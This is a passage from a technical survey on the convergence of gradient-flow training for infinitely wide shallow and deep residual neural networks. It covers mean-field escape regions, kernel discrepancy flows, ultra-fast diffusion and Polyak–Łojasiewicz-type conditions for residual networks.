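so S² − 4m² is constant. If w and θ start as independent standard Gaussians, then m = 0 and S = 2, and the constant is 4. Hence S = 2√(1 + m²), and

dm/dt = 2(1 − m)√(1 + m²).

The right-hand side is positive for every m < 1, so m rises towards 1. The solution is

m(t) = (q − 1)/(q + 1), with q = sinh(2√2 t + ln(1 + √2)).

At time 1, m is 0.907 and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0044.

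The law converges too. The factor 1 − m is the same for all neurons and affects only their speed. Each neuron's w + θ is multiplied by a common factor that tends to √(1 + √2), about 1.55, and its w − θ is divided by the same factor. The limit is a Gaussian law in which w and θ each have variance √2 and covariance 1. It is a minimiser because m = 1.

The same calculation works for any initial law with finite second moment. The flow tends to a minimiser unless every neuron starts on the line θ = −w, as they do in the earlier examples that end or stay at (0, 0). In a finite network, one neuron off the line is enough, so this example needs much less than full support.

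### How much of parameter space the initial law must cover

Chizat and Bach use a weaker, topological condition. For a bounded activation, they assume that all initial output weights lie between −r and r and that the support of the initial law separates the level w = −r from the level w = r, meaning that every continuous path from one level to the other meets the support. In the simplest example, every output weight is zero and the inner parameters are spread over their whole space, so the support is the entire level w = 0.

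The flow is continuous and invertible, so training can bend this sheet but cannot tear it. At any time, some neuron therefore has inner parameters arbitrarily close to any given θ. Suppose the network has one output and g_μ(θ) is negative. If the neuron has a positive output weight, its first variation is negative and it can begin to escape. If its output weight is negative, then dw/dt = −g is positive and w rises through zero. Chizat and Bach prove that, near a point where g_μ is negative and has zero gradient, θ hardly moves during this rise, so g_μ(θ) is still negative when w becomes positive.

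If multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c², as with a ReLU neuron, only the direction of the parameter vector matters, so support on a sphere around the origin is enough. Petit and colleagues regard their full-support assumption as convenient rather than sharp.

No finite network satisfies any of these conditions, since a finite set of points neither fills the space nor separates two parts of it.

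### Three ways to build an escape region

The theorem does not determine whether non-minimising laws have escape regions; this depends on the activation. Below, we write g for g_μ at the non-minimising law μ, and gₜ for its counterpart at a nearby law μₜ.

*Bounded activations with one output.* The region consists of neurons with w ≥ r and g(θ) ≤ −η, for suitable positive r and η. (If g takes only positive values, one reverses the signs.) The inner parameters move at velocity −w∇gₜ(θ), so on the boundary g = −η,

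dg(θ)/dt = −w ∇g(θ)·∇gₜ(θ).

If ∇gₜ is close enough to ∇g, their inner product is positive and g decreases, so no neuron can leave the region. Inside it, w grows at a rate of at least η/2.

The 2018 proof used a fixed positive lower bound on |∇g| along the boundary, which is valid if the boundary is bounded. But g tends to a limit g_∞ along each ray from the origin, and its gradient typically decays like 1/|θ|. A change of 0.01 in the gradient could then reverse its direction at distances beyond about 100 from the origin, and neurons could leave there however close μₜ was to μ.

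Petit and colleagues correct the argument by multiplying gradients by |θ|. If −η is also not a critical value of g_∞, then |θ||∇g(θ)| stays above a positive constant on the distant boundary. They also assume that |θ||∇gₜ(θ) − ∇g(θ)| tends to zero, uniformly in θ, as μₜ approaches μ. The two gradients then point the same way at every distance. They verify the new assumption for sigmoid, tanh and softsign when the k-dimensional inputs have a continuous density that decays faster than |x|^(−k−2) and the labels satisfy mild conditions.

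When the network has several outputs, w is a vector whose direction v = w/|w| moves during training, so a fixed sublevel set of one function no longer controls the neuron. Petit and colleagues therefore assign to each direction v in some open set an inner parameter Θ(v), which is a local minimum of θ ↦ g(θ)·v with positive curvature in every direction. The escape region is a tube of neurons with large |w| and with θ close to Θ(v). In this tube, θ is pulled back towards Θ(v) at a rate proportional to |w|, while Θ(v) moves at a speed of order 1/|w|, so θ stays close to Θ(v) when |w| is large.

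Such a tube exists whenever |g(θ)|² has a local maximum with a non-degenerate Hessian. The result applies to finite data sets, but they must be large enough. If the vectors (x, 1) of the training inputs do not span the space of inner parameters, then g is constant in some direction and no local maximum can be non-degenerate. A network with 1,000 inputs therefore needs at least 1,001 training examples for this construction.

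*Activations with two different slopes.* GELU and SiLU are smooth, but at large arguments they look like ReLU. More generally, suppose that σ′ has different limits at +∞ and −∞. For large parameters, the first variation is then approximately

|w||θ| h(w/|w|, θ/|θ|),

where h depends only on the two directions. The escape region contains the neurons for which |w| and |θ| are both large, their ratio lies between 1/M and M for some M > 1, and h ≤ −η. The directions approximately follow the gradient descent of h, so h stays below −η. Both |w| and |θ| grow exponentially, and their ratio moves towards 1.

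The slopes must differ because otherwise the activation looks linear from far away, and distant neurons respond only to errors that correlate with a linear function of the input. With different slopes, combinations of the limiting neurons can approximate any output function, so any remaining error makes h nonzero somewhere. The limiting activation has a kink. Petit and colleagues smooth it out by assuming that the inputs have a density, which excludes finite data sets.

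| Escape region | Activations | Outputs | Inputs | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel set of g | sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | density with fast decay | g has a suitable regular value |
| Tube around Θ(v) | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus, logsigmoid | any number | finite sixth moment | \|g\|² has a non-degenerate local maximum |
| Large w and θ | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus, logsigmoid | any number | density | h has a nonzero regular value |

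The remaining assumption must hold at every law that is not a minimiser. For bounded activations with several outputs, only the tube is available. It is much smaller than the other two regions, so a given initial law puts less mass in it. Petit and colleagues call a better understanding of this case a major open question.

### Why regular values are hard to verify

A *regular value* of a function is one it attains only where its gradient is nonzero. If −η is not regular, the region's boundary contains a point with zero gradient, where an arbitrarily small change in gₜ can push neurons out.

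By Sard's theorem, if a function of k variables is k times continuously differentiable, its critical values form a set of length zero, so almost every value is regular. This can fail for less smooth functions. In 1935 Whitney constructed a continuously differentiable function on the plane that is not constant along a connected set of critical points, so its critical values include a whole interval. Chizat and Bach consider such cases artificial and of little practical importance.

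For a sigmoid network, g is smooth if the inputs have enough finite moments, so Sard's theorem applies to g itself. Applying it to g_∞ is harder. At infinity a sigmoid neuron becomes a step function, and g_∞ is the total error over a half-space of inputs, so its smoothness depends on that of the error. The error includes the network's output at the law μ. Differentiating that output many times requires high moments of μ, and we don't know in advance that a limit of training has them.

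With a finite data set and an analytic activation such as tanh, g is a finite sum of analytic functions, so Sard's theorem holds without further conditions. But g_∞ then jumps whenever a half-space gains or loses a data point, and the first construction fails for unbounded boundaries.

Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, proves the required property for ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs. For eight or more dimensions, he finds similar functions that lack it, and he expects it to fail in some cases of interest.

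### A single attention layer

An attention layer fits the same framework, with heads in place of neurons. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, a head takes a weighted average of the tokens, with the weight of xᵢ proportional to exp(xᵢ·Axₙ), and multiplies it by the value matrix V. The matrix A again replaces the product KᵀQ of the key and query matrices. V plays the role of w, and A plays the role of θ.

The first construction requires V to be a scalar, so it covers only scalar tokens. A is then also a scalar, and each interval on which g ≤ −η has at most two endpoints. Petit and colleagues need only one nonzero regular value of g and no condition at infinity. For vector tokens they use the tube, which requires |g|² to have a non-degenerate local maximum at every non-minimising law and the inputs to have a finite fourteenth moment. If the flow starts from a sub-Gaussian law with full support and converges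 in W2, its limit is a global minimiser. The initial loss may be large, unlike in the results for deep transformers.

Extending the first construction to vector tokens would require controlling very large matrices A as well as the moving direction of V. As A grows, the weights concentrate on the token with the highest score. Petit and colleagues prove that the output of the head converges to that token in mean square, uniformly over the directions of A, if the inputs have a bounded continuous density and a finite second moment. But the first construction also needs r times the derivative of g at rA to converge as r grows. For two tokens in the plane and a matrix A of rank one, they find a smooth input density for which this scaled derivative grows at least like ln r.

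The layer in the theorem stands alone, without the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward blocks of a transformer.

### What follows for finite networks

A finite network cannot have full support, but the result still bounds the loss of a wide one. Suppose that the infinitely wide flow starts from a sub-Gaussian law with full support and converges in W2, and that the initial laws of networks with N neurons converge to that initial law in W2 as N → ∞. Petit and colleagues deduce that, for every δ > 0, all sufficiently wide networks train to a loss within δ of the infimum.

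Let T be a time at which the infinitely wide network's loss is within δ/2 of the infimum. The finite flows converge to the infinite one on the bounded interval [0, T], so for large N the finite network's loss is within δ of the infimum at time T and cannot increase afterwards. The required width depends on T and on how fast the finite flows converge, and the theorem bounds neither.

Chizat and Bach tested how many particles or neurons are enough in practice. In one experiment, they tried to recover five spikes on a circle from a noisy, low-pass-filtered signal. Each particle had a position and a weight, and the particles started on a uniform grid with weight zero. Gradient descent failed to find a minimiser with 6 particles but succeeded with 10 and with 100. In another experiment, a ReLU network with two inner parameters per neuron learned labels that a four-neuron network had generated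 from normally distributed inputs. Stochastic gradient descent, started from a small sphere around the origin, failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

They also compared gradient descent with a simpler method that fixes the inner parameters and optimises only the output weights. This makes the problem convex, but the number of neurons required grows exponentially with dimension. On synthetic problems that included ReLU and sigmoid networks in dimension 100, gradient descent on all parameters needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest minimiser has. These results suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds at modest widths, at least when a small network generated the data. The ReLU experiment used the ordinary parametrisation, to which the 2018 theorem does not apply.

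### When the parameters do not converge

If the loss has no minimiser, as with the logistic loss on data that the network can separate, the flow cannot converge in W2 from any initial law that the theorem covers. The theorem does not determine whether the loss still tends to its infimum.

A weight penalty can keep the parameters bounded, but it may also stop the escape. With a penalty ½ε|w|², the growth equation becomes

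d/dt (½|w|²) = −g_{μₜ}(θ)·w − ε|w|².

The first term on the right grows only linearly in |w|, so the weight of a neuron with a bounded activation stops growing at a finite value. Chizat and Bach allow only penalties that scale in the same way as the neuron, such as |w| for bounded activations. The squared penalty that makes Isobe's trajectories compact does not scale this way for bounded activations.

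Chizat and Bach already weaken the convergence assumption for bounded activations. They require only that the signed measure giving the total output weight at each θ converges, so the assumption can still hold when large output weights cancel.

For ReLU networks, Wojtowytsch replaces the assumption that the parameters converge with a condition on the learned function. He assumes that the loss is convex with bounded slope, like the logistic loss, or that the data are bounded. The initial law must satisfy |w| ≤ |θ|, a condition that the flow preserves, and give positive mass to every open cone in this region. The inputs must be spread out, for example with a density that decays fast enough, so finite data sets are again excluded. Under these conditions and the regular-value assumption, the loss tends to its infimum if and only if the first variation F′(μₜ) converges as t → ∞, in which case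 its limit must be zero. The first variation depends on μₜ only through the output function, so the parameters need not converge, and a minimiser need not exist.

The proof compares two estimates of the second moment N(t) = ∫(w² + |θ|²) dμₜ. Its square root is the W2 distance from μₜ to the point mass at the origin, so the earlier bound on how far the law can move gives, for T < t,

√N(t) ≤ √N(T) + √((t − T)(F(μ_T) − F(μₜ))).

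Since the loss converges, the last factor is as small as we like for large T, and N(t)/t tends to zero.

Suppose now that F′(μₜ) converges to a limit other than zero. A ReLU neuron's first variation is multiplied by c² when its parameters are multiplied by c, so there is a cone in which the limit is at most −κ(w² + |θ|²) for some κ > 0. Neurons in this cone stay there and move outwards exponentially fast. N(t) would then grow exponentially, which contradicts the first estimate. If the limit is zero, the convexity of the loss gives

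dN/dt ≤ −4(F(μₜ) − inf F) + o(1),

where o(1) tends to zero as t → ∞. A gap that stayed above a positive number would eventually make N negative, so the gap must close.

When the slope of the loss is bounded, the gradients of the first variations share one Lipschitz constant, so every sequence of times has a subsequence along which F′(μₜ) converges. Wojtowytsch therefore does not have to assume that limits exist, and the only open question is whether they all agree. If they do, and the second moments stay bounded along some sequence of times, a minimiser exists, although the parameter laws need not converge to it.

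The bound N(t)/t → 0 follows from the energy balance alone, so it also holds for the smooth activations of Petit and colleagues. In their second and third constructions, the distance between μₜ and μ matters only because it controls the change in R′ at the network's output, so it is enough to assume that the output function converges in mean square over the data and impose the condition on g or h at this limiting function. If the limit did not attain the infimum of the loss, a fixed mass p of neurons would have squared output weights growing at least linearly in t, contradicting the bound. Under these assumptions, the loss tends to its infimum for these networks too, even if the parameters do not converge.

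Convergence of the output function is still an assumption. The energy balance allows the function to drift ever more slowly without converging, as the average f̄ does in Park and Pego's example. Wojtowytsch counts the uniqueness of the limit among the most relevant open questions in the theory of machine learning.

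## Shallow networks: how fast the loss falls without noise

The escape argument gives no convergence rate, because the share of neurons that escape may be arbitrarily small. A rate follows if, all along the flow, the metric slope is at least some function of the gap between the loss and its global minimum. For the squared loss, several groups have proved such inequalities by treating the loss as a squared distance between two measures.

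### Training as attraction and repulsion

Suppose that a *teacher* network with parameter law ν generates the labels, and that we train a *student* network with parameter law μ. Writing E for the average over the data, the squared loss is

F(μ) = ½E[(∫Φ dμ − ∫Φ dν)²] = ½∬ K(u, u′) d(μ − ν)(u) d(μ − ν)(u′), with K(u, u′) = E[Φ(u)Φ(u′)].

The function K, called a *kernel*, measures how strongly the outputs of two neurons correlate. Without the ½, the double integral is the square of a distance between μ and ν if no two different laws give the same network. This distance is usually called the *kernel mean discrepancy* or maximum mean discrepancy.

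The first variation is

F′(μ)(u) = ∫K(u, u′) dμ(u′) − ∫K(u, u′) dν(u′),

and each neuron moves down its gradient. If K decreases with distance, the first term pushes the student's neurons apart and the second pulls them towards the teacher's. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, compare this to positive charges that move through a fixed negative background, with so much friction that they have no inertia.

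If the kernel is smooth, a student law with finitely many atoms keeps finitely many atoms along the flow. Boufadene and Vialard (2023) point out in *On the global convergence of Wasserstein gradient flow of the Coulomb discrepancy* that it therefore cannot converge to a teacher law with a density. The rates below therefore concern student laws with densities, which correspond to infinitely wide networks.

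### The Coulomb kernel

Boufadene and Vialard study the kernel of electrostatics, which in three dimensions is proportional to 1/|u − u′|. In any dimension, it is the inverse of the negative Laplacian, so the first variation V = F′(μ) solves −ΔV = μ − ν, where μ and ν also stand for the densities. The loss is displacement convex on the line, where the kernel is a multiple of −|u − u′|, but generally not in higher dimensions.

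On a space that is bounded and has no edge, such as a sphere or a torus, integration by parts gives

F(μ) = ½∫|∇V|² du and |∂F|²(μ) = ∫|∇V|² dμ.

The two integrals differ only in their weights. If the density of μ is at least α everywhere, then |∂F|² ≥ 2αF, which is the PL inequality. No single constant works for all laws, because α may be zero, so we also have to check that the density stays positive during training. The continuity equation shows that the density around a moving particle obeys

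dμ/dt = μ(ν − μ).

The student's density rises where it is lower than the teacher's and falls where it is higher. If both μ₀ and ν are at least α, the student's density therefore never drops below α, and the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2αt). Boufadene and Vialard prove exponential convergence for densities that are bounded, bounded away from zero and Hölder continuous.

Chizat and colleagues extend this to all bounded densities on the torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined. Every such flow converges to ν in a weak sense. If ν ≥ α > 0, the convergence is exponential even when the initial density is zero in some regions. The velocity field has divergence −ν in those regions, so their volume shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

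Convergence is slower when the teacher's density ν is zero in some regions. There, the density equation becomes dμ/dt = −μ², so the surplus mass decays only like 1/t. In one-dimensional simulations with such a teacher, Chizat and colleagues found that the student's minimum density fell at this rate and the loss no longer decayed exponentially.

Boufadene and Vialard also prove that the Coulomb discrepancy has no local minimum in W2 except ν. This property is weak because it also holds for other kernels. For any kernel, replacing a share a of μ by the same share of ν multiplies F by (1 − a)² and moves μ by a W2 distance of at most order √a. The metric slope may still be zero, as in the product example. A stronger result is that μ is not critical if it differs from ν only on a set of lower dimension than the whole space.

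Convergence from every initial measure remains unproved, even on bounded spaces without an edge. In Euclidean space, the repulsion could also push mass to infinity.

### Why smoother kernels are slower

Chizat and colleagues vary the kernel's smoothness by taking K_s to be the inverse of (−Δ)^s on a d-dimensional torus with sides of length 1. The Coulomb kernel is the case s = 1. At small distances, K_s generally behaves like |u − u′|^(2s−d), so a larger s means a smoother kernel.

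Let the teacher's law be uniform and let the student's density be 1 + A cos(2πku₁), a small wave of frequency k. Its crests have too many neurons and its troughs too few. The kernel averages over neighbouring crests and troughs, which nearly cancel when k is large, so the first variation has amplitude only A(2πk)^(−2s). Taking the gradient to find the velocity multiplies this by 2πk. Taking the divergence to find the change in density multiplies it by 2πk again. To first order in A,

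dA/dt = −(2πk)^(2−2s) A.

For the Coulomb kernel, the exponent is zero and all waves decay at the same rate. For smoother kernels, fine ripples last much longer than broad ones, as the times needed to halve A show:

| Frequency k | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 27 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2,740 | 10.8 million |

Frequencies have no upper limit, so for s > 1 no exponential rate can hold for every initial error. But a smooth error contains little of the high frequencies. Suppose the amplitude at frequency k starts at most at (2πk)^(−γ). The contribution of this frequency to √F is then at most of order

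(2πk)^(−γ−s) exp(−(2πk)^(2−2s) t).

By time t, waves with (2πk)^(2s−2) much smaller than t have almost vanished. The largest remaining contribution, of order t^(−(γ+s)/(2(s−1))), comes from waves with (2πk)^(2s−2) close to t. The loss is of the order of the square of that contribution, t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

Chizat and colleagues prove this rate for the full nonlinear flow, for every s > 1, but only near the teacher. Both densities must be at least some α > 0. The initial density needs γ square-integrable derivatives, with γ > d/2, and the teacher's needs γ + s. If the initial loss is below a threshold that depends on these data, then

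F(μₜ) ≤ F(μ₀)(1 + t/C)^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

For γ = 2, the exponent is 4 when s = 2 and 2.5 when s = 3. The wave calculation shows that no larger exponent can hold for all initial laws of the same smoothness when the teacher is uniform.

The proof has to compare the slope with the loss. A wave of frequency k and amplitude A contributes about A²(2πk)^(−2s) to the loss but only about A²(2πk)^(2−4s) to the squared slope. For s > 1 and large k, the second is much smaller, so a law can have a noticeable loss and almost no slope. A bound on the γ-th derivatives limits how much of the loss can come from high frequencies, and it leads to

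|∂F|² ≥ cF^β, with β = 1 + (s − 1)/(γ + s).

This is a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent below ½, and the general rate for that case gives the power of t in the theorem.

The constant c is positive only while the density stays away from zero and its derivatives stay bounded. For s = 1, the density equation prevents the density from reaching zero. For s > 1, this is not guaranteed, and high-frequency oscillations can appear during training. Chizat and colleagues control both problems by assuming a small initial loss and estimating how fast the derivatives can grow.

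They suspect that some restriction on the initial loss may be necessary, because finite ReLU networks can have strict local minima. But all their one-dimensional simulations with s = 2 converged to the teacher, including those that started far from it.

### ReLU networks and mass that changes

A ReLU neuron without a bias outputs w max(a·x, 0). This depends only on the direction ω = a/|a| and the product w|a|, so we can describe a network by a measure on the sphere of directions, with mass w|a| at ω. Training changes this mass, but W2 is defined only between measures of equal mass, so we need another distance.

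One way to define it starts from the Benamou–Brenier formula, which Peyré gives in his survey. It states that W2(μ₀, μ₁)² is the least value of ∫∫|v|² dμ_r dr over all curves from μ₀ to μ₁ that solve the continuity equation with velocity v, where r runs from 0 to 1. The *Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao distance* also allows mass to grow or shrink at a rate g,

∂_rμ_r + div(vμ_r) = gμ_r,

and its square is the least value of ∫∫(|v|² + ¼g²) dμ_r dr. For example, changing a mass from m₀ to m₁ without moving it costs a distance of |√m₁ − √m₀|, so growing from 1 to 4 costs 1.

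The factor ¼ comes from the geometry of the neurons. Suppose a neuron's output scales with the square of the length ℓ of its parameter vector, and assign the neuron mass ℓ². If the mass grows at relative rate g, then ℓ grows at speed ½gℓ. The squared speed is ¼g²ℓ², which is the mass times ¼g². W2 assigns the same value to this outward motion in parameter space.

In the gradient flow for this distance, mass moves with velocity −∇V and grows at the rate −4V, where V is again the first variation. The loss falls at the rate

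∫(|∇V|² + 4V²) dμ.

Mass therefore grows wherever V is negative, even if ∇V is zero there and nothing moves.

Chizat and colleagues write the training of a wide ReLU network as a flow of this type when the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The network's kernel acts on high frequencies like K_s with s = (d + 3)/2. Since s is at least 2, a ReLU network never has the favourable behaviour of the Coulomb kernel.

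They prove that the loss again falls at least as fast as a multiple of t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)) if the initial loss is small enough. The initial density must have γ ≥ s − 1 derivatives and the teacher's must have γ + 1. They also assume that each density is positive everywhere and takes the same value at ω and −ω, and that d is odd, though they expect the condition on d to be unnecessary.

Positive densities mean positive output weights, so the network can represent a smooth even function only after a large enough constant is added to the function. If output weights may have either sign, the student needs two measures, one for each sign. Adding the same measure to both leaves the output unchanged, so there are many possible limits, and convergence is harder to prove.

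The smoothness the theorem requires grows with the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, d = 99 and s = 51, so the initial density needs 50 derivatives and the teacher's density needs 51. With exactly this much smoothness, the loss falls like t^(−2.02). The theorem does not specify C or the permitted initial loss, and both may depend on d. Chizat and colleagues know of no earlier convergence result for networks of this kind whose teacher has a density. Previous local results covered teachers with a sparse measure, such as a few neurons.

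They also trained a student of 800 neurons to match a teacher of 800 neurons, with inputs on a circle. The loss fell slightly faster than the predicted power of t. When they kept the mass of each neuron fixed and let only its direction move, the loss fell more slowly at first but at a similar rate later. Training with fixed masses worked because the student and teacher had the same total mass, and a flow that conserves mass cannot reach a teacher with a different total.

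### Solving for the output weights at once

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, obtain a faster flow by giving the output weights, at every moment, their best values for the current inner parameters θ, so that only θ follows a gradient flow. Ordinary gradient descent approaches this *two-timescale* training when the output weights have a much larger learning rate than the inner parameters. Marion's earlier paper, *Two-timescale regime for global convergence of neural networks*, proves global convergence in this regime for a simple problem with one-dimensional inputs, without requiring a very large number of neurons.

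Let μ now be the law of θ alone, w(θ) the output weight at θ, and Y the target function. With a penalty of strength ε on the output weights, the loss that remains after choosing the best w is, up to a factor ε, the *reduced functional*

F_ε(μ) = min over w of (1/(2ε)) E[(∫wφ dμ − Y)²] + ∫w² dμ.

For a finite network, finding the best w means solving a linear system at each step.

Suppose that Y = ∫φ dν for a teacher measure ν, and that no other measure produces the same function. We take ν to be a probability measure here, though it may also be signed. As ε tends to zero, the network has to fit Y exactly. The output weight must then be the density ratio ν/μ, and the functional becomes

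F₀(μ) = ∫(ν/μ)² dμ = 1 + ∫(ν/μ − 1)² dμ.

The last integral is the *chi-square divergence* between the two laws, which is zero only if μ = ν. For example, let the teacher be uniform on a circle of length 1, and let the student have density ½ on one half and 3/2 on the other. The student's output weights must then be 2 on the first half and 2/3 on the second, and F₀ = 4/3.

In this limit the squared loss is zero from the start. Training only reduces the size of the output weights, by moving the inner parameters towards the teacher's law. The rate therefore describes how fast the network learns the teacher's features, not how fast its loss falls.

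The first variation of F₀ is −(ν/μ)², so neurons move towards places where the student has too little mass. For a uniform teacher, the flow is

∂ₜμ = div((2/μ²)∇μ).

This is an *ultra-fast diffusion* equation, in which mass spreads faster where the density is lower. A small wave of frequency k now decays at the rate 2(2πk)². A wave of frequency 10 therefore decays 100 times faster than one of frequency 1, whereas under the kernel K₂ it decays 100 times more slowly.

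Iacobelli, Patacchini and Santambrogio had studied this equation in work on approximating a measure by finitely many points. They proved that, on a torus or a bounded convex domain, if the logarithms of both densities are bounded, the mean squared difference between μₜ and ν tends to zero exponentially. Barboni and colleagues apply this theorem to the features of the network and point out that the geometry of the domain does not make the rate depend on dimension.

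The densities can still bring in such a dependence. The proven rate contains the factor e^(−6B), where B bounds the logarithms of the densities during training. Suppose the teacher's density is a product of k one-dimensional densities, each with minimum ½. Its minimum is 2^(−k), so B is at least k ln 2 and the factor is at most 64^(−k). The theorem does not cover teachers with finitely many neurons, because they have no density.

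The convergence rate also depends on how we measure training time. F_ε is the penalised loss divided by ε, so its gradient is larger by a factor of 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the learning rate of the inner parameters has to grow like 1/ε to keep the same convergence rate.

For a fixed ε > 0, Barboni and colleagues prove that the reduced functional F_ε falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t, with a constant that does not depend on ε. The proof bounds F_ε by a constant times its metric slope, which gives dF_ε/dt ≤ −cF_ε² for some c > 0. This bound holds if the densities stay bounded and away from zero during training, which Barboni and colleagues have to assume. The theorem also requires replacing the usual penalty ∫w² dμ, which pulls the output weights away from their teacher values, with one such as ∫(w − 1)² dμ for a teacher of total mass 1. Under further smoothness assumptions, the flows for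 ε > 0 approach the ultra-fast diffusion on bounded time intervals as ε → 0.

The experiments include cases that the theorems don't cover. The code that rbarboni published in *VarPro* includes ReLU networks with one-dimensional features, radial-basis-function networks with two-dimensional features, and deep residual networks trained on CIFAR10 images.

For ε > 0, a network with N neurons follows the infinitely wide one up to an error of order N^(−1/k)e^(Ct), where k ≥ 3 is the number of inner parameters per neuron. With the penalty ∫w² dμ, C grows like 1/ε². A small ε brings the flow close to the fast diffusion, but reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 shortens the time over which this bound is useful by a factor of about 100.

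## Deep networks: global convergence from a small initial loss

Lu and co-authors in 2020, and Ding and co-authors in 2021 and 2022, extended the conditional theorem for shallow networks to infinitely deep residual networks. According to Barboni and colleagues, all three papers show that if the parameters converge during training, their limit is a global minimiser of the loss L. The 2021 paper assumes an additional regularising term, which the 2022 paper removes. The 2020 and 2022 results require infinitely many neurons in each layer.

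Depth need not create bad critical points. To see why, take the block uσ(w·x + b), a finite data set with distinct inputs, and a critical layerwise law whose inner parameters (w, b) are spread densely over their whole space. The adjoint formula for the gradient in u gives E[σ(w·X_s + b) p_s] = 0 for every (w, b), where X_s are the features and p_s the costates at depth s. The features of different inputs stay distinct, because solutions of a differential equation with different starting points cannot meet. If σ is not a polynomial, the functions (w, b) ↦ σ(w·x_i + b) are linearly independent for finitely many distinct points x_i, so p_s must be zero for every training example. The costate solves a linear equation in depth, so it is also zero at the output. For the squared loss, every output therefore equals its target.

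The calculation does not prove the conditional theorems, because widely spread laws can converge to one that is not spread. It also does not help if the flow has no limit, which can happen in a very simple deep network. Let v(x, θ) = θx in one dimension, so that the output is e^M x, where M is the mean parameter, and always has the same sign as the input. For input 1 and target −1, the loss is ½(e^M + 1)², which tends to its infimum ½ only as M → −∞. Every neuron moves at velocity −(e^M + 1)e^M. Starting from M = 0, the mean is −6.9 at time 1,000 and continues to fall roughly like −ln t. In a 2024 talk, Barboni and colleagues say that some trajectories of deep residual networks are known to diverge, but that they never see this numerically.

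### A slope that controls the loss

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard prove convergence instead of assuming it, at the price of a small initial loss. Suppose that, for every layerwise law within distance R of the initial law η₀,

|∂L|²(η) ≥ c L(η) for some c > 0.

This is the PL inequality with minimum value zero, restricted to a ball. By the length argument, the flow cannot leave the ball if its length bound 2√(L(η₀)/c) is less than R, that is, if

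L(η₀) < cR²/4.

The loss then decays at least as fast as e^(−ct), and the parameters converge to a law with zero loss.

The product example, in which a neuron (w, θ) outputs wθ and the target is 1, shows how c depends on the initial law. With S = ∫(w² + θ²) dμ, the squared slope is

|∂F|²(μ) = (1 − m)² S = 2S F(μ).

So the constant is 2S, and it vanishes at the point mass at the origin, where the flow gets stuck. Since √S is the W2 distance from μ to that point mass, it falls by at most R within a ball of radius R. The best choice is R = ½√S₀, where S₀ is the initial value of S, and the condition becomes

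F(μ₀) < S₀²/32.

If w and θ start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the initial loss is ½ and the condition holds when the variance is above 2. With variance 1 the condition fails, although the exact solution shows that the flow still reaches zero loss. If all the mass starts at (a, −a), the loss is ½(1 + a²)² and the bound is only a⁴/8, so the condition fails for every a. It must fail in this case because the flow ends with loss ½ rather than zero.

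### The tangent kernel of a residual network

For a deep network, the role of S falls to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. Let there be n training examples, and write X_s^i and p_s^i for the features and costate of example i at depth s. Barboni and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that belongs to the outer weights u. Squaring it and averaging over neurons gives

|∂L|²(η) ≥ (1/n²) ∫ Σ_{i,j} k_s(X_s^i, X_s^j) p_s^i·p_s^j ds, with k_s(x, x′) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b) dη_s.

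The function k_s is the outer-weight part of the *tangent kernel*, which describes how a small step of training at one input affects the output at another. The values of k_s at pairs of the n training examples form an n × n matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If λ_s is the smallest eigenvalue, the double sum is at least λ_s Σ|p_s^i|².

It remains to compare the costates with the loss. At the output, |p₁|² = 2ℓ for the squared loss. Going backwards through the network, the costate can shrink by at most a factor that depends on the second moment of η. This step uses the residual form of the layers. In an ordinary network, a layer whose weights are all zero blocks the backward signal, but a residual layer with zero weights passes it on unchanged. With Λ(η) for the integral of λ_s over depth, the result is

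|∂L|²(η) ≥ (2e^(−C)/n) Λ(η) L(η).

Λ is positive if σ grows at most linearly and is not a polynomial, the inputs are distinct, and the inner parameters are spread densely over their space. It is small when two inputs are nearly equal, and such inputs are hard to fit if their targets differ. For σ = cos, with w a standard Gaussian and b uniform between 0 and π, the kernel is ½e^(−|x−x′|²/2). The smallest eigenvalue for two inputs at distance δ is then ½(1 − e^(−δ²/2)), which is 0.197 for δ = 1 and 0.0025 for δ = 0.1.

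A network of finite width can also have Λ > 0. Barboni and colleagues show that a large enough random sample of neurons satisfies the conditions for convergence with high probability, because these conditions still hold after small changes to the initial law. However, a layer with N neurons gives a kernel matrix of rank at most N, so λ_s = 0 whenever N < n. Some share of the layers must therefore have at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

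### The theorem and its condition on the data

Barboni and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue Λ changes by at most a fixed multiple of nD, where D is the layerwise distance. So if Λ(η₀) = λ₀, then Λ is at least λ₀/2 within a distance R of η₀, where R is of order λ₀/n. The constant c is also of order λ₀/n, so cR²/4 is of order (λ₀/n)³.

Their theorem assumes an activation with two continuous derivatives and a bounded first derivative, such as tanh or GELU, and a loss with |∇ℓ|² ≥ 2ℓ, such as the squared loss. If

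λ₀ > 0 and L(η₀) < Cλ₀³/n³,

then every gradient flow from η₀ converges in D to a law with zero loss, and

L(ηₜ) ≤ L(η₀) e^(−Cλ₀t/n).

The constant C depends on the second moment of η₀, and the proof's value for C shrinks exponentially as this moment grows. C does not depend on the number of layers, whereas Barboni and colleagues cite several earlier convergence theorems for deep networks whose conditions become impossible to satisfy as the depth tends to infinity. The initial law need not vary smoothly with depth. For this block, Barboni and colleagues prove that a flow exists and is unique if the initial parameters lie in a bounded region.

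The inequality holds only near a suitable starting point, and elsewhere L can have critical points that are not global minimisers. With tanh, for example, the law with every parameter at zero is a critical point for any data, because each part of the gradient contains a factor σ(0) or u, and both are zero there.

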